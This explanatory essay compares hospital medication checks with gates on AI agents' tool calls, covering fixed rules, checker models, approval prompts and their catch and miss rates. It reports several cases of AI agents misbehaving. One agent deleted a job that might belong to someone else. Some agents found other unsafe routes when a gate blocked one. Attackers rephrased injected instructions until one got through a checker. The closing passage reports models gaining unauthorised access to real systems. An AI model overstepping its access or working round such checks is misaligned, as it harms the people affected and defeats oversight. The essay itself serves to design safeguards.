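# Should AI agents verify instructions before consequential tool calls? The evidence from medication safety

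## How medication checks compare with checks on AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Programmers are the heaviest users so far, but companies also use agents in customer service, sales and finance, where a mistake can send money to the wrong person or destroy a record. Many developers therefore add a check after an agent chooses an action and before it acts.

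In hospitals, a pharmacist, one or two nurses and several pieces of software may check a dose before a patient receives it, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often these checks find mistakes. Research on AI agents is much newer. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents and included 38 studies, all from 2022 or later.

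### One dose, from order to patient

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets conditions that hospitals must meet to take part in its insurance programmes. Its guidance for hospital inspectors, *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), divides the medication process into five stages: ordering, transcribing and verifying, dispensing, administering, and monitoring. *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US government patient-safety site PSNet, explains that the right dose of heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting, depends on the patient's weight, and that too much causes bleeding while too little allows clots.

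A doctor enters an order that names the patient, the drug, the dose, how to give it, how often, and the prescriber. If the dose looks too high or the drug clashes with another, the ordering software can show a prescribing alert. In hospitals that still use paper, a clerk must read and copy the order; electronic ordering avoids misread handwriting. Except in emergencies, a pharmacist then checks the order for allergies, interactions, duplicate treatment and an unsuitable dose before releasing the first dose.

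On the ward, a nurse confirms the "five rights": right patient, right drug, right dose, right route and right time. In barcode medication administration, the nurse also scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the electronic order. For high-risk drugs such as heparin, many hospitals also require a double check by a second nurse. The double check is independent if each nurse works through every step separately and neither tells the other anything about what to expect. If one does, the check is primed. Because double checks take a second nurse's time, *Medication Administration Errors* (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, 2021) advises hospitals to reserve them for the drugs and procedures with the highest risk.

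The five rights cover how a drug is given. CMS warns that a nurse can follow them strictly and still give a harmful dose if the prescriber or pharmacy made a mistake earlier. Its "right dose" check includes whether the prescribed amount is unsafe, which may reveal a gross overdose but not that the doctor chose the wrong drug.

### One action, from request to payment

A customer might ask an online shop to refund their last order. The shop's agent searches the customer's records, picks an order and decides to refund it. To send the money, the agent must issue a tool call, a request that makes software do something. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software, a call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the details the tool needs (*Tools*, 2026). A refund tool would receive an order number and an amount, and no money would move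 until the payment system acted on them.

A gate is any check that a tool call must pass before it runs. The shop could put one in several places:

- A fixed rule in the application can inspect the arguments. Sample code from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, holds a call for approval if its subject line contains the word "refund"; another rule might refuse any amount above a ceiling.
- A checker model, a second AI model, can judge the proposed call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each risky action and reasons at length only about those that the quick decision flagged.
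- An approval prompt stops the agent and asks a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out the steps: the software records an interruption instead of executing the call, saves the state of the run, waits for someone to approve or reject the call, and then resumes the same run.
- The payment system can apply its own controls. The Model Context Protocol obliges the software that provides a tool to validate every input and to control access.

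The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. In a sample of 998,481 calls to its models, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude, the company's own model, classified the calls from what was visible in the traffic, so it would have missed safeguards elsewhere in a customer's system.

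### Four questions for a gate

In hospitals, the five rights and the barcode scan check that the action matches the instruction. This comparison is fairly mechanical because a drug order has to state the patient, drug, dose and route. People instruct agents more loosely. Anthropic reports that when a user said "cancel my job", an agent found the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A mechanical check can't settle such a case because the instruction doesn't specify which job to cancel. Anthropic also found that when its checker let dangerous actions through, it had usually identified the danger but had mistaken a vague or earlier approval for consent to that particular action.

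A gate may also need to check whether the instruction came from someone entitled to give it. In hospitals, the order carries the prescriber's name, and law and hospital policy determine who may prescribe. OpenAI gives similar advice for agents that do security work, where the gate should compare the target, the arguments and the identity behind the call with an approved scope. But an agent also reads web pages, files and the output of other tools, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them (prompt injection). Medicine has no real equivalent, since a drug's label doesn't tell the nurse to give it to a different patient. Authority is also harder to establish when one agent hands a task to another. The task reaches the second agent as its user's request, so an idea the first agent came up with by itself can look fully authorised.

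An instruction can also be genuine but wrong. The customer may have asked for a refund on an order that the shop should replace, or an employee may have typed an extra zero. Prescribing alerts and the pharmacist's review exist to catch this kind of error in medication orders, but the equivalent checks on AI agents are limited. A refund ceiling would stop the extra zero, but a checker that mainly works out what the user authorised is little help when the user authorised a mistake.

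The last check is whether the situation is still what the instruction assumed. CMS tells inspectors to confirm that an order was still in force when the nurse gave the drug, and it notes that some drugs call for checking vital signs or blood results first. Orders without a stated duration must also expire automatically after a period that the medical staff set in advance. An agent can make the same kind of mistake, for instance by deleting a server that it takes for a test copy when colleagues depend on it. Approval prompts add another risk, because the situation can change while the agent waits. If a manager approves a refund hours after the agent paused, a colleague may already have paid it, and a gate that checks only the saved request will let the second payment through. The remedy is to look up the customer's order again just before the call runs.

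### How far the comparison carries

In both settings, people repeat a check many times, mostly on actions that are fine, while under pressure to proceed. A nurse has to give a time-critical drug within thirty minutes of the scheduled time. A programmer whose agent stops for permission has to click before the work continues, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of such prompts.

Medication administration errors are common in hospitals, but harmful ones are rare. Such an error is a dose given in a way that departs from the order, the preparation instructions or hospital policy. Across 91 studies in which researchers watched staff at work, MacDowell and colleagues report median error rates of 8% to 25%. For hospitalised children, *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (2026) reports a pooled rate of 32% of doses. Most of these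 errors do no lasting damage. CMS cites an estimate that 4.7% of hospital stays involve some harm from drugs, and PSNet puts the preventable share of such harm at about half. Since a stay usually involves many doses, a harmful mistake affects well under one dose in a hundred. A person who checks doses therefore sees many minor errors but gets little practice at recognising serious ones.

The most obvious difference is the resources each check requires. A second nurse has to leave another patient, whereas a fixed rule can inspect every tool call at almost no cost. A checker model adds some expense and delay but does not tire. So the advice to ration double checks, which is sound on a ward, may be too restrictive for software.

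A second model may add less protection than a second nurse. Anthropic's checker was a Claude model judging the actions of a Claude agent. The company hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent can't persuade it, much as an independent double check keeps one nurse's expectations from the other. But the two models still share training, so if an agent infers from a server's name that nobody needs it, a checker from the same family may well infer the same. Two nurses have overlapping training too, but many of their errors are slips of attention, which are less likely to coincide.

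Hospital studies measure how well checks catch accidental errors, but AI agents also face deliberate attacks. Someone who plants instructions for an agent can keep changing the wording until one version gets through, so a check's good record against honest mistakes is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker.

The last difference favours agents, because many of their actions can be undone, whereas a nurse cannot take back an injection. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside a project without consulting the checker because a programmer can restore an earlier version. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The sample covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, when nearly half of all calls concerned software engineering. The share would probably be higher among agents that send payments or write to medical records. A gate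 is most needed for consequential calls, where a mistake would cause harm that is large or hard to undo.

### Catch rate, miss rate and false alarm rate

A gate's catch rate is the share of wrong actions it stops, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct actions it stops. In Anthropic's tests, its checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. The table applies those two rates to an invented case in which 100 of an agent's 10,000 calls are wrong.

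| | Gate stops the call | Gate lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Correct calls | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |

The gate here catches 83 of 100 wrong calls and also stops 40 of 9,900 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its 123 stops are justified. If only 10 of the 10,000 calls were wrong, the same gate would stop about 8 of them and still stop 40 correct ones, so five in six stops would be needless. The gate would work as well as before, but anyone reviewing its stops would find it far more annoying.

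Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Anthropic's quick filter, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. In the invented case, that means 7 misses instead of 17, but about 840 false alarms instead of 40. The miss rates are rough. With only 52 actions, a measured rate of 17%, or nine misses, is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody refused or flagged, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody caught.

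Users accept 93% of prompts, but this rate alone doesn't show how well the checks work, because users could be approving without reading or 93% of the actions could have been fine.

A high catch rate also does not guarantee a good result for the whole task. Dantas and colleagues describe one study of agents that handle transactions, in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the gate blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. The finding has not yet been replicated.

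### What different studies can show

In a randomised simulation, researchers randomly assign staff to work with or without a check, and plant harmless errors for them to find. Because the assignment is random, a difference in errors found between the groups is good evidence that the check caused it. The researchers also know how many errors there were because they planted them. However, they cannot tell how the same people would behave hundreds of doses into an ordinary week, when nobody has planted errors.

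A before-and-after study counts errors on hospital wards before and after a check is introduced. The barcode study that MacDowell and colleagues cite used this design and found 41% fewer errors, not counting timing errors. The conditions are real, but other things, such as staffing, training or the ordering software, also change over the same months and may account for some of the difference.

In direct observation, a researcher follows nurses on their rounds, records each dose, and compares it with the order. This finds many errors that staff never report and shows how people carry out checks in practice. It is weaker evidence of whether checking reduces errors, because if nurses choose to double-check the doses that worry them, checked and unchecked doses differ from the start. Results also depend heavily on what the researchers count as an error and how they look for it. Among the studies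 pooled in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, the administration error rate was 3.2% in an American children's intensive care unit, where researchers worked from telephone and electronic records, and 68% in a Malaysian neonatal unit, where they used direct observation.

Most tests of gates on agents resemble the simulation with planted errors, usually without the random assignment. When Anthropic ran its checker on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%, a third of its miss rate on the real actions. That gap is a reason to be wary of miss rates measured only on artificial errors, though it does not prove that such errors are easier to spot, because the two sets contain different kinds of wrongdoing. Dantas and colleagues used a scale from clinical medicine to grade the evidence behind nine main claims about agent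 safety, and gave seven the lowest grade.

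## Checking the action against the order: barcode scanning and fixed rules

A nurse's mistake at the bedside usually reaches the patient, because no later step can stop it. According to *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration*, 34% of harmful drug events in hospitals arise while staff are giving drugs, and staff catch fewer than 2% of these before they finish. Barcode scanning adds a check against the order just before the nurse gives the drug.

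### What the scanner compares

The nurse works from the patient's electronic medication record, which lists each dose the patient is due. *Bar Code Medication Administration Technology* (Shah, Lo and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical sequence, in which the nurse scans a staff badge, the patient's wristband and the drug. The software uses the wristband to open the patient's record and the drug's barcode to look for a matching order due at about that time. If it finds one, it approves the dose and enters it in the record. If the nurse has picked up another patient's tablets, or tablets of the wrong strength, a warning appears on the screen before the patient takes anything. In many systems the nurse can acknowledge the warning and carry on.

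The scan checks some of the five rights better than others. It identifies the patient and the drug directly, and it checks the time against a clock. For the dose, it can read only the strength encoded in the barcode, so a nurse who draws up too much from the correct vial gets no warning. For the route, it can show that the nurse is holding an injection when the order calls for a tablet, but it can't show where the nurse injects the drug.

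### One hospital before and after

The 41% reduction in errors that MacDowell and colleagues cite comes from *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane, Yoon and colleagues, 2010). The study covered 35 adult wards of a 735-bed American teaching hospital, which introduced scanning a few wards at a time. Observers watched nurses give 6,723 doses on wards without scanning and 7,318 on wards with it. Without scanning, nurses worked from a paper chart and checked the dose and the patient's identity by eye.

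Errors other than timing errors fell from 11.5% of doses to 6.8%. Shah and colleagues list the rates for several types:

| Error | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Wrong dose | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Wrong route | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Dose wrongly documented | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| All errors except timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| More than an hour early or late | 16.7% | 12.2% |

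About half of the overall fall was in documentation errors. If the categories don't overlap, the error types not in the table fell only from about 5.3% to 4.6% combined, and they make up most of the remaining errors. Wrong-dose errors fell by less than half.

Two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed the patient (potential adverse drug events). Excluding timing errors, the rate of these fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%, so the benefit was not limited to paperwork. Shah and colleagues add that life-threatening errors did not fall significantly, though such errors may be too rare to show a difference even in 14,000 doses. Fewer doses were given early or late, but the potential harm from bad timing did not change.

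### How much credit the scanner deserves

The hospital introduced the scanner and the electronic medication record at the same time. Under the old system, doctors entered orders on a computer and someone then copied them by hand onto the paper chart. Poon and colleagues found copying errors in 6.1% of orders on wards that still copied orders by hand and none on wards with the new system. That improvement came from the electronic record, which removed the copying step, and not from the scanner.

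The record probably explains part of the other gains. The software documents each dose, so the nurse has fewer chances to document it wrongly. A nurse who follows a miscopied chart gives the wrong dose, so more accurate charts should also mean fewer wrong doses.

A scanner also cannot react to an omitted dose, because nobody picks up the drug to scan it. *Scanning medication administration systems* (Raban, Gates and Westbrook, 2021) describes a study in a neonatal intensive care unit where preventable harm from drugs fell from 0.86 to 0.43 events per 1,000 doses, while the rate did not change in beds without the technology. This is some of the best evidence for scanning systems because it measures actual harm and has a comparison group. Yet most of the improvement came from fewer omitted doses, which a list of doses due could have achieved without a scanner.

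Raban and colleagues found eleven studies of scanning and administration errors. Only three tested scanning without introducing an electronic record at the same time, which is too few to say how much scanning contributes on its own. Reorganising the work may matter too, since Poon and colleagues note that their results required significant changes to how staff worked.

### Results in other hospitals

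Most of the other evidence also favours scanning, but it is weak. None of the eleven studies was a randomised trial, and eight had no control group. An earlier review of controlled trials, *Impact of interventions designed to reduce medication administration errors in hospitals* (2014), gives a risk ratio of 0.71 for scanning with an electronic record, or 29% fewer errors (confidence interval 5% to 47% fewer). *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* reports, from four systematic reviews, that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong drug, dose, patient or route but has little effect on timing errors, and that results vary considerably between studies.

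Results vary even within a hospital. In one American hospital that Shah and colleagues include, errors fell from 8.0% to 3.4% on medical and surgical wards but hardly changed in intensive care (11.0% to 9.9%). The wards had improved mainly by omitting fewer doses, and intensive care had few omissions to begin with. Raban and colleagues describe another study in which errors fell on one ward but not on a second, apparently because nurses on the second ward gave drugs differently.

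Packaging could also affect which errors scanning catches. US hospitals mostly use unit-dose packaging, in which each dose comes in its own labelled packet, so one scan covers one dose. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* calls this packaging a cornerstone of the American system. Where nurses count tablets out of a larger box, the scan can confirm the box but not the number of tablets in the cup. Tan, Bingham and Tong (2025) looked for studies from hospitals without unit-dose packaging and found only four. Two gave weak evidence and one gave moderate evidence that scanning reduced some types of error, while the fourth gave weak evidence that it increased timing errors. They single out dosage errors as needing better studies.

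A newer meta-analysis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025), provides little evidence about scanning itself because it groups scanning with infusion pumps and a heparin calculator. It found that this category, "workflow smart technologies", reduced errors more than training or other measures.

*Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026), from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), includes better use of barcodes among its new recommendations. Much of the advice concerns which barcode the nurse scans. When a pharmacy adds a drug to a bag of fluid, the manufacturer's barcode on the bag may identify only the fluid, as InpharmD's *What are best practices for medication barcode scanning?* explains, so scanning it may not verify the added drug. ISMP therefore recommends that the pharmacy cover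 that barcode with a label for the finished product. For bags that arrive ready-mixed, it recommends that the pharmacy leave its own barcode off so that the nurse has to scan the manufacturer's.

Many hospitals do not yet fully follow recommended practices for barcode scanning. ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* reports answers from 93 people, nearly all in the United States. Of these, 78% said their pharmacy fully followed the advice to test-scan new products on arrival, 57% said the same of covering misleading barcodes, and 33% reported full compliance with the advice on clear warning messages and sounds. One barrier respondents mentioned was that users mistake the scanner's beep for approval, when it only means that the scanner has read the code.

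### Fixed rules for tool calls

A fixed rule can do the same job for an agent. It compares the arguments of a proposed call, such as a payee, an amount, an account number or a file path, with a trusted record, and refuses the call if they differ. The rule doesn't use a language model, so the same call and the same record always produce the same answer. Such rules are also fast. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tests them on work that one agent hands to another, and each check takes microseconds.

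This kind of check suits only some arguments. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a gate that looks up recipients, accounts, credentials, file references and product identifiers in a list of values from earlier, harmless runs. It leaves out message texts and web addresses, which change with every call. Such a list can show that the company has paid an account before, but not that it owes that account money today. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a stricter system for 199 tools. Each effect of a call, such as reading a record or placing a trade, needs an exact permission from the application's own control system, and sensitive changes also need a separate review and a fresh, single-use confirmation.

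Software can also remove the copying step, as the electronic record did on the wards. A language model that retypes a card number at each stage of a payment may get a digit wrong. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the customer enters the number once, the software tests it with a checksum that catches most typing errors, and later steps fetch the stored value, so the model never has to retype it.

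### A payment checked against a purchase order

Suppose a company orders 40 chairs at €150 each. An employee enters this as purchase order 7315 in the purchasing system, and the finance team keeps the supplier's bank details in a separate register. When the invoice arrives by email, the company's agent reads it and proposes a payment call. Before the call runs, a gate compares it with both records.

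| Argument | Agent's call | Company's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 7315 | 7315, open, nothing paid yet | Match |
| Payee | Furniture supplier | Furniture supplier | Match |
| Amount | €6,000 | €6,000 | Match |
| Bank account | Ends in 9032 | Ends in 4471 | Mismatch |

Someone has forged the invoice by copying the supplier's letterhead and putting in a different account number. The agent read the invoice correctly, and a second model that saw only the invoice could easily approve the payment. The gate stops the payment because it takes the account number from the register, which the forger cannot edit.

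Now suppose the invoice is genuine, but the employee typed 40 on the order when the office needed 14. Every line matches, so the gate lets the payment through.

The designer also has to decide how exact a match must be. If the supplier adds €12 for delivery, a rule that requires exactly €6,000 will stop a legitimate payment. Allowing a small difference in the amount would avoid that false alarm at little risk, but the bank account number must match exactly.

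### How fixed rules have performed in tests

The most detailed results concern the commands that coding agents run. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a gate on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid commands from a human-written collection. The rest were invalid, in four equal groups: nonexistent programs, broken syntax, invented long options and invented short options (options are settings that change what a program does). The gate used the computer to check whether the program existed and the syntax was sound, and compared the options with those in the program's help text.

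The gate caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and stopped 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under three milliseconds. All the misses and false alarms came from the check on options, which caught about 92% of the invented ones. The program and syntax checks made no mistakes. Each of the 198 false alarms involved a real option that the gate had failed to extract from the help text. A nurse may get a needless warning for a similar reason, when the pharmacy has not registered a new product.

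The 95.8% is an average over four groups whose sizes Althoubi chose, and the rate would be lower for an agent that mostly invented options. Althoubi and the gate both used help texts to determine which options were invalid, which makes that part of the test easier. When the gate stopped judging one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and catches did not fall. But none of the planted errors was of that kind, so the test could not have shown a loss. Althoubi tried only 42 commands from a real model, and all were valid, so the study gives no estimate of how many real mistakes the gate would catch. The study still usefully advises blocking a call when an exact check fails and only warning when the reference itself may be incomplete.

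Company policies are harder to turn into rules. Several groups have tried it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a written policy. The airline policy includes two warnings that the booking software doesn't enforce the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds a gate that checks each change to a booking against the rules and the current database. If the gate refuses a change, the agent receives an ordinary error message.

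The largest of these tests, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), covers 1,968 trials for each model on airline and retail tasks. When agents broke the rules, enforcement improved compliance without reducing the share of tasks they completed. This is much better than the result Dantas and colleagues describe, where agents with a gate rarely finished a task both safely and correctly. But the test measures compliance with the same rules that the gate enforces. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting violations with a second, hand-written set of rules that the gate does not use.

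Fixed rules can also cover only the parts of a policy that software can test. *LEANGUARD*'s 45 rules for 43 tools cover only what the tools can enforce. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts 32 built-in checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools, and suggests that the airline has fewer because its policy is more complex. Even a simple rule can be unclear. The retail policy lets an agent modify an order only once but doesn't say whether a failed attempt counts. A programmer has to decide this before the rule can run, whereas a person applying the policy can wait until an attempt fails.

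### Why a record works better than a second look

Someone who rechecks the same information can easily repeat the same mistake. A nurse who misread a label may misread it again, and a model that accepted a forged invoice may accept it again. Using a fixed rule to compare the information with a separate record fails only if the record is also wrong or the rule leaves out the detail that matters. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) makes this argument for software that extracts data from documents. It pairs a model judge with checks that use no model, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total, so that accuracy doesn't depend on both the extracting model and the judge being right.

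Hospital wards provide some evidence for this. At the hospital Poon and colleagues studied, nurses had been checking doses and identities by eye, and errors fell when software took over the comparison. Scanning also makes a check more likely to happen at all. On a London surgical ward in Shah and colleagues' review, the share of doses that nurses gave without checking the patient's identity fell from 82.6% to 18.9% after the ward introduced scanning together with electronic prescribing and automated dispensing. Skipped scans still limit the benefit. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital said scanning saved time because it could replace a colleague's check.

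The closest comparison for agents is a small pilot in *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), which gave an agent multi-step research questions and recorded whether a fixed check or a model judge prompted each correction. Fixed checks prompted eight of the nine corrections. But the pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, and the judge received only what had already passed the fixed checks, so it had less left to find.

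The gate works only if the record is correct and up to date when the call runs. If a forger persuades the finance team to change the supplier's account in the register, the gate will approve the forged invoice and stop the genuine one. An agent that can edit the register can cause the same failure by accident, so the agent that makes payments should not have permission to edit it.

The action also needs a machine-readable label that belongs to the right thing. In Althoubi's tests on 640 code edits, some edits specified which line numbers to replace. When the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of these edits changed the wrong lines without producing an error. Edits that quoted the surrounding code never changed the wrong place when the software required a single exact match, because they either found the quoted text or failed visibly. A line number is like a drug's position on a shelf, while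 quoted code is more like a barcode on the packet. Similarly, if a payment tool requires a supplier number and a purchase order number, a gate can look both up, but if the tool accepts an instruction such as "pay the chair invoice", the gate has nothing to compare.

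## Checking whether the order itself is right

The payment gate could not catch the order for 40 chairs instead of 14, because the mistake was in the purchase order itself. A more exact gate of the same kind would only ensure that the company pays for exactly 40. Catching the error takes information that did not come from the order.

A nurse who gives a harmful dose exactly as ordered has generally not made a medication administration error, so counts of these errors miss harmful orders. They would, however, include a nurse who gave the safe dose instead without telling anyone. When Poon and colleagues found fewer errors after a hospital introduced scanning, they were mainly measuring how well doses matched orders.

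### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he took 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of the one he was due.

Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the university, reconstructed the case for his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) and retells it in the video *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* Most other published accounts draw on his, so their agreement with it does little to confirm it, and they differ on some details.

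The error began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to correct the original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, according to Salber in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a review of the book. The doctor typed 160 without noticing that the screen was in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied it by the patient's weight. The number of tablets is consistent with this explanation. If one tablet holds the intended 160 mg, 38½ tablets hold 6,160 mg, which is 160 mg per kilogram for a patient who weighs 38.5 kg.

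Accounts differ on why the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram. Salber writes that the software kept the unit from the previous order, whereas EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, reports that this unit was the default for patients under 40 kg. Both could be true, since the default would have applied to a 38.5 kg patient from the first order. EyeWorld also reports that the pharmacist entered the dose, but Wachter and Salber both say the doctor did.

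The ordering software flagged the overdose. Wachter recounts that the doctor dismissed the alert and a pharmacist then dismissed another. Doctors at the hospital received about 30,000 alerts a month, he writes, and pharmacists received 160,000. Colleagues had advised the doctor to ignore the alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019).

A pharmacy robot then supplied the tablets. In an article that EyeWorld summarises, Wachter suggested that a person counting them out might have asked questions. This is plausible, though nobody can test it.

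The nurse was covering an unfamiliar ward and, according to EyeWorld, had previously given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a vein. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) describes what happened next. The dose seemed large to the nurse, who considered asking the head nurse but saw that the head nurse was busy. The nurse scanned the first tablet, and the screen confirmed the dose, which The World rounds to 39 tablets. The nurse thought the patient might be in a research programme. Hours after swallowing the tablets, the patient had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

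| Step | What the dose was up against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | A safe dose | Warning, which the doctor dismissed |
| Alert to the pharmacist | A safe dose | Warning, which the pharmacist dismissed |
| Dispensing robot | The order | Robot supplied 38½ tablets |
| Nurse's own judgement | Experience of normal doses | Doubt, but no question to a colleague |
| Barcode scan | The order | Match |

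The number entered was right but the unit was wrong, and the scan flagged nothing. The scan worked as designed, because the tablets were the right drug for the right patient in the quantity ordered. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, wrongly reports that the error was one wrong number in a single field and that the safety systems flagged the dose each time.

The scan may have made things worse. The nurse doubted whether the dose was sensible, and the scan showed only that it matched the order, which is easy to mistake for confirmation that the dose was sensible. Wachter told The World that people defer to computers because they are used to the computer being right more often than they are.

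Automation had also removed people who might have noticed the error. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) reports from Wachter's book that electronic ordering replaced a paper process of up to 50 steps. Each step could introduce a copying error, but at many of them someone also saw the number. Skeptical Scalpel, a surgeon who blogs under that name, lists the findings of the hospital's own investigation: overly complex ordering software, a nurse on an unfamiliar ward, a busy pharmacy full of distractions, alert fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning their superiors or the computer. Wachter still thinks computers make care safer on balance.

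### Radiology agents and misleading documents

An agent can make a similar mistake when a document it relies on is false. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated radiology department with invented patients. The agents had three kinds of task: recording a finding and whether anyone had communicated it, preparing the radiology part of a draft for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), and updating the status of a recommended follow-up.

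The researchers wrote 48 cases, 16 for each task. They also made second versions of 43 cases, each with a plausible but misleading statement in one outside document. A transfer letter might put a collapsed lung on the wrong side, or an old scan might read as if it were current. The statements contained no instructions to the agent, so these cases did not test prompt injection.

Six agents each worked through all 91 versions at three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes. At the lowest level, the software checked permissions and basic facts, such as whether the patient existed. The next level added 11 fixed rules, such as one requiring a cited source to exist, be the current version and belong to the right patient and examination. The highest level also added a checker model, which compared each proposed entry with every document the agent could access and judged whether the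 sources supported it. When a check blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice.

A program without a language model then compared each entry with reference answers that three radiologists had agreed on. An episode counted as a serious error if the agent completed at least one action that could immediately affect the patient's care, such as ruling out a finding that was present.

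| Protection | Episodes with a serious error (95% confidence interval) | Change from permissions only, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7% to 26.2%) | |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% (11.0% to 22.3%) | −2.8 (−6.1 to +0.5) |
| Fixed rules and checker model | 13.2% (8.0% to 18.4%) | −6.2 (−9.5 to −3.0) |

The two layers together removed about a third of the serious errors. The interval for the rules alone includes zero, so they may have had no effect. Adding the checker to the rules cut errors by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). The researchers describe these averages across the six agents as exploratory, and the effect was not clear for any single agent.

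The choice of agent made a bigger difference than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a serious error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, in 27.1%. A Claude model helped draft the cases, which could have favoured the Claude agent, although the radiologists revised them all.

Misleading documents raised the error rate from 14.9% to 25.0% when agents had permissions only. With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of the misleading versions still ended in a serious error. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these episodes, and equally often whether or not a serious error followed, so the records don't support careless reading as the explanation. Agents cited that document as their source in 58% of their seriously wrong statements. One agent, MiniMax M3, often erred without opening the document. The others mostly read the false statement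 and believed it, so telling them to read more would probably do little.

The fixed rules mainly checked where a statement came from. In one episode, an agent documenting a scan that showed a blood clot in the lung tried to record that staff had communicated a finding from an earlier chest X-ray. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. But a transfer letter that names the wrong side can be genuine, current and about the right patient, so the rules can't detect the error, much as the scanner in San Francisco couldn't detect that the order was wrong.

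The checker model could compare the documents with one another, but serious errors did not fall when Eminovic and colleagues tried a more capable checker (+2.1 points, −4.3 to +8.4). They replaced the small checker, Gemma-4-31B, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. Sonnet blocked 135 actions, compared with 240 for Gemma, and a similar share of its blocks were justified. They conclude that the remaining errors came from false content that looked well supported, and that the checker's ability was not the main limit. With only two agents and one run, the test can't rule out a modest benefit.

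### Needless blocks and incomplete corrections

In the radiology study, 64% of the 196 actions blocked by fixed rules alone would have been correct, as would 68% of the 595 blocked when the checker was added. Half of the fixed rules' unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a task's status that the designers had not written a check for. Althoubi's gate for commands also relied on an incomplete reference.

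The needless blocks did not measurably reduce the share of tasks that agents completed correctly. That share was 3.3 points higher with the rules (−1.5 to +8.1) and another 1.6 points higher with the checker added (−2.5 to +5.6). An agent that met a needless block could usually rephrase the entry and continue. Needless blocks would be a greater burden if a person had to review each block. With both safeguards, a reviewer would have had to look at nearly one block per task, and two in three would have been false alarms.

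Even in episodes with at least one justified block, a serious error remained in 41 of 170. Sometimes the agent deleted only the claim that the gate had rejected and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content. A gate should therefore check the whole revised entry, not just the part it first rejected.

### When the instruction rests on a false premise

The misleading statements in the radiology cases came from outside documents. An instruction can also contain a false statement about the agent's own situation, which the agent has more reason to believe. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet.

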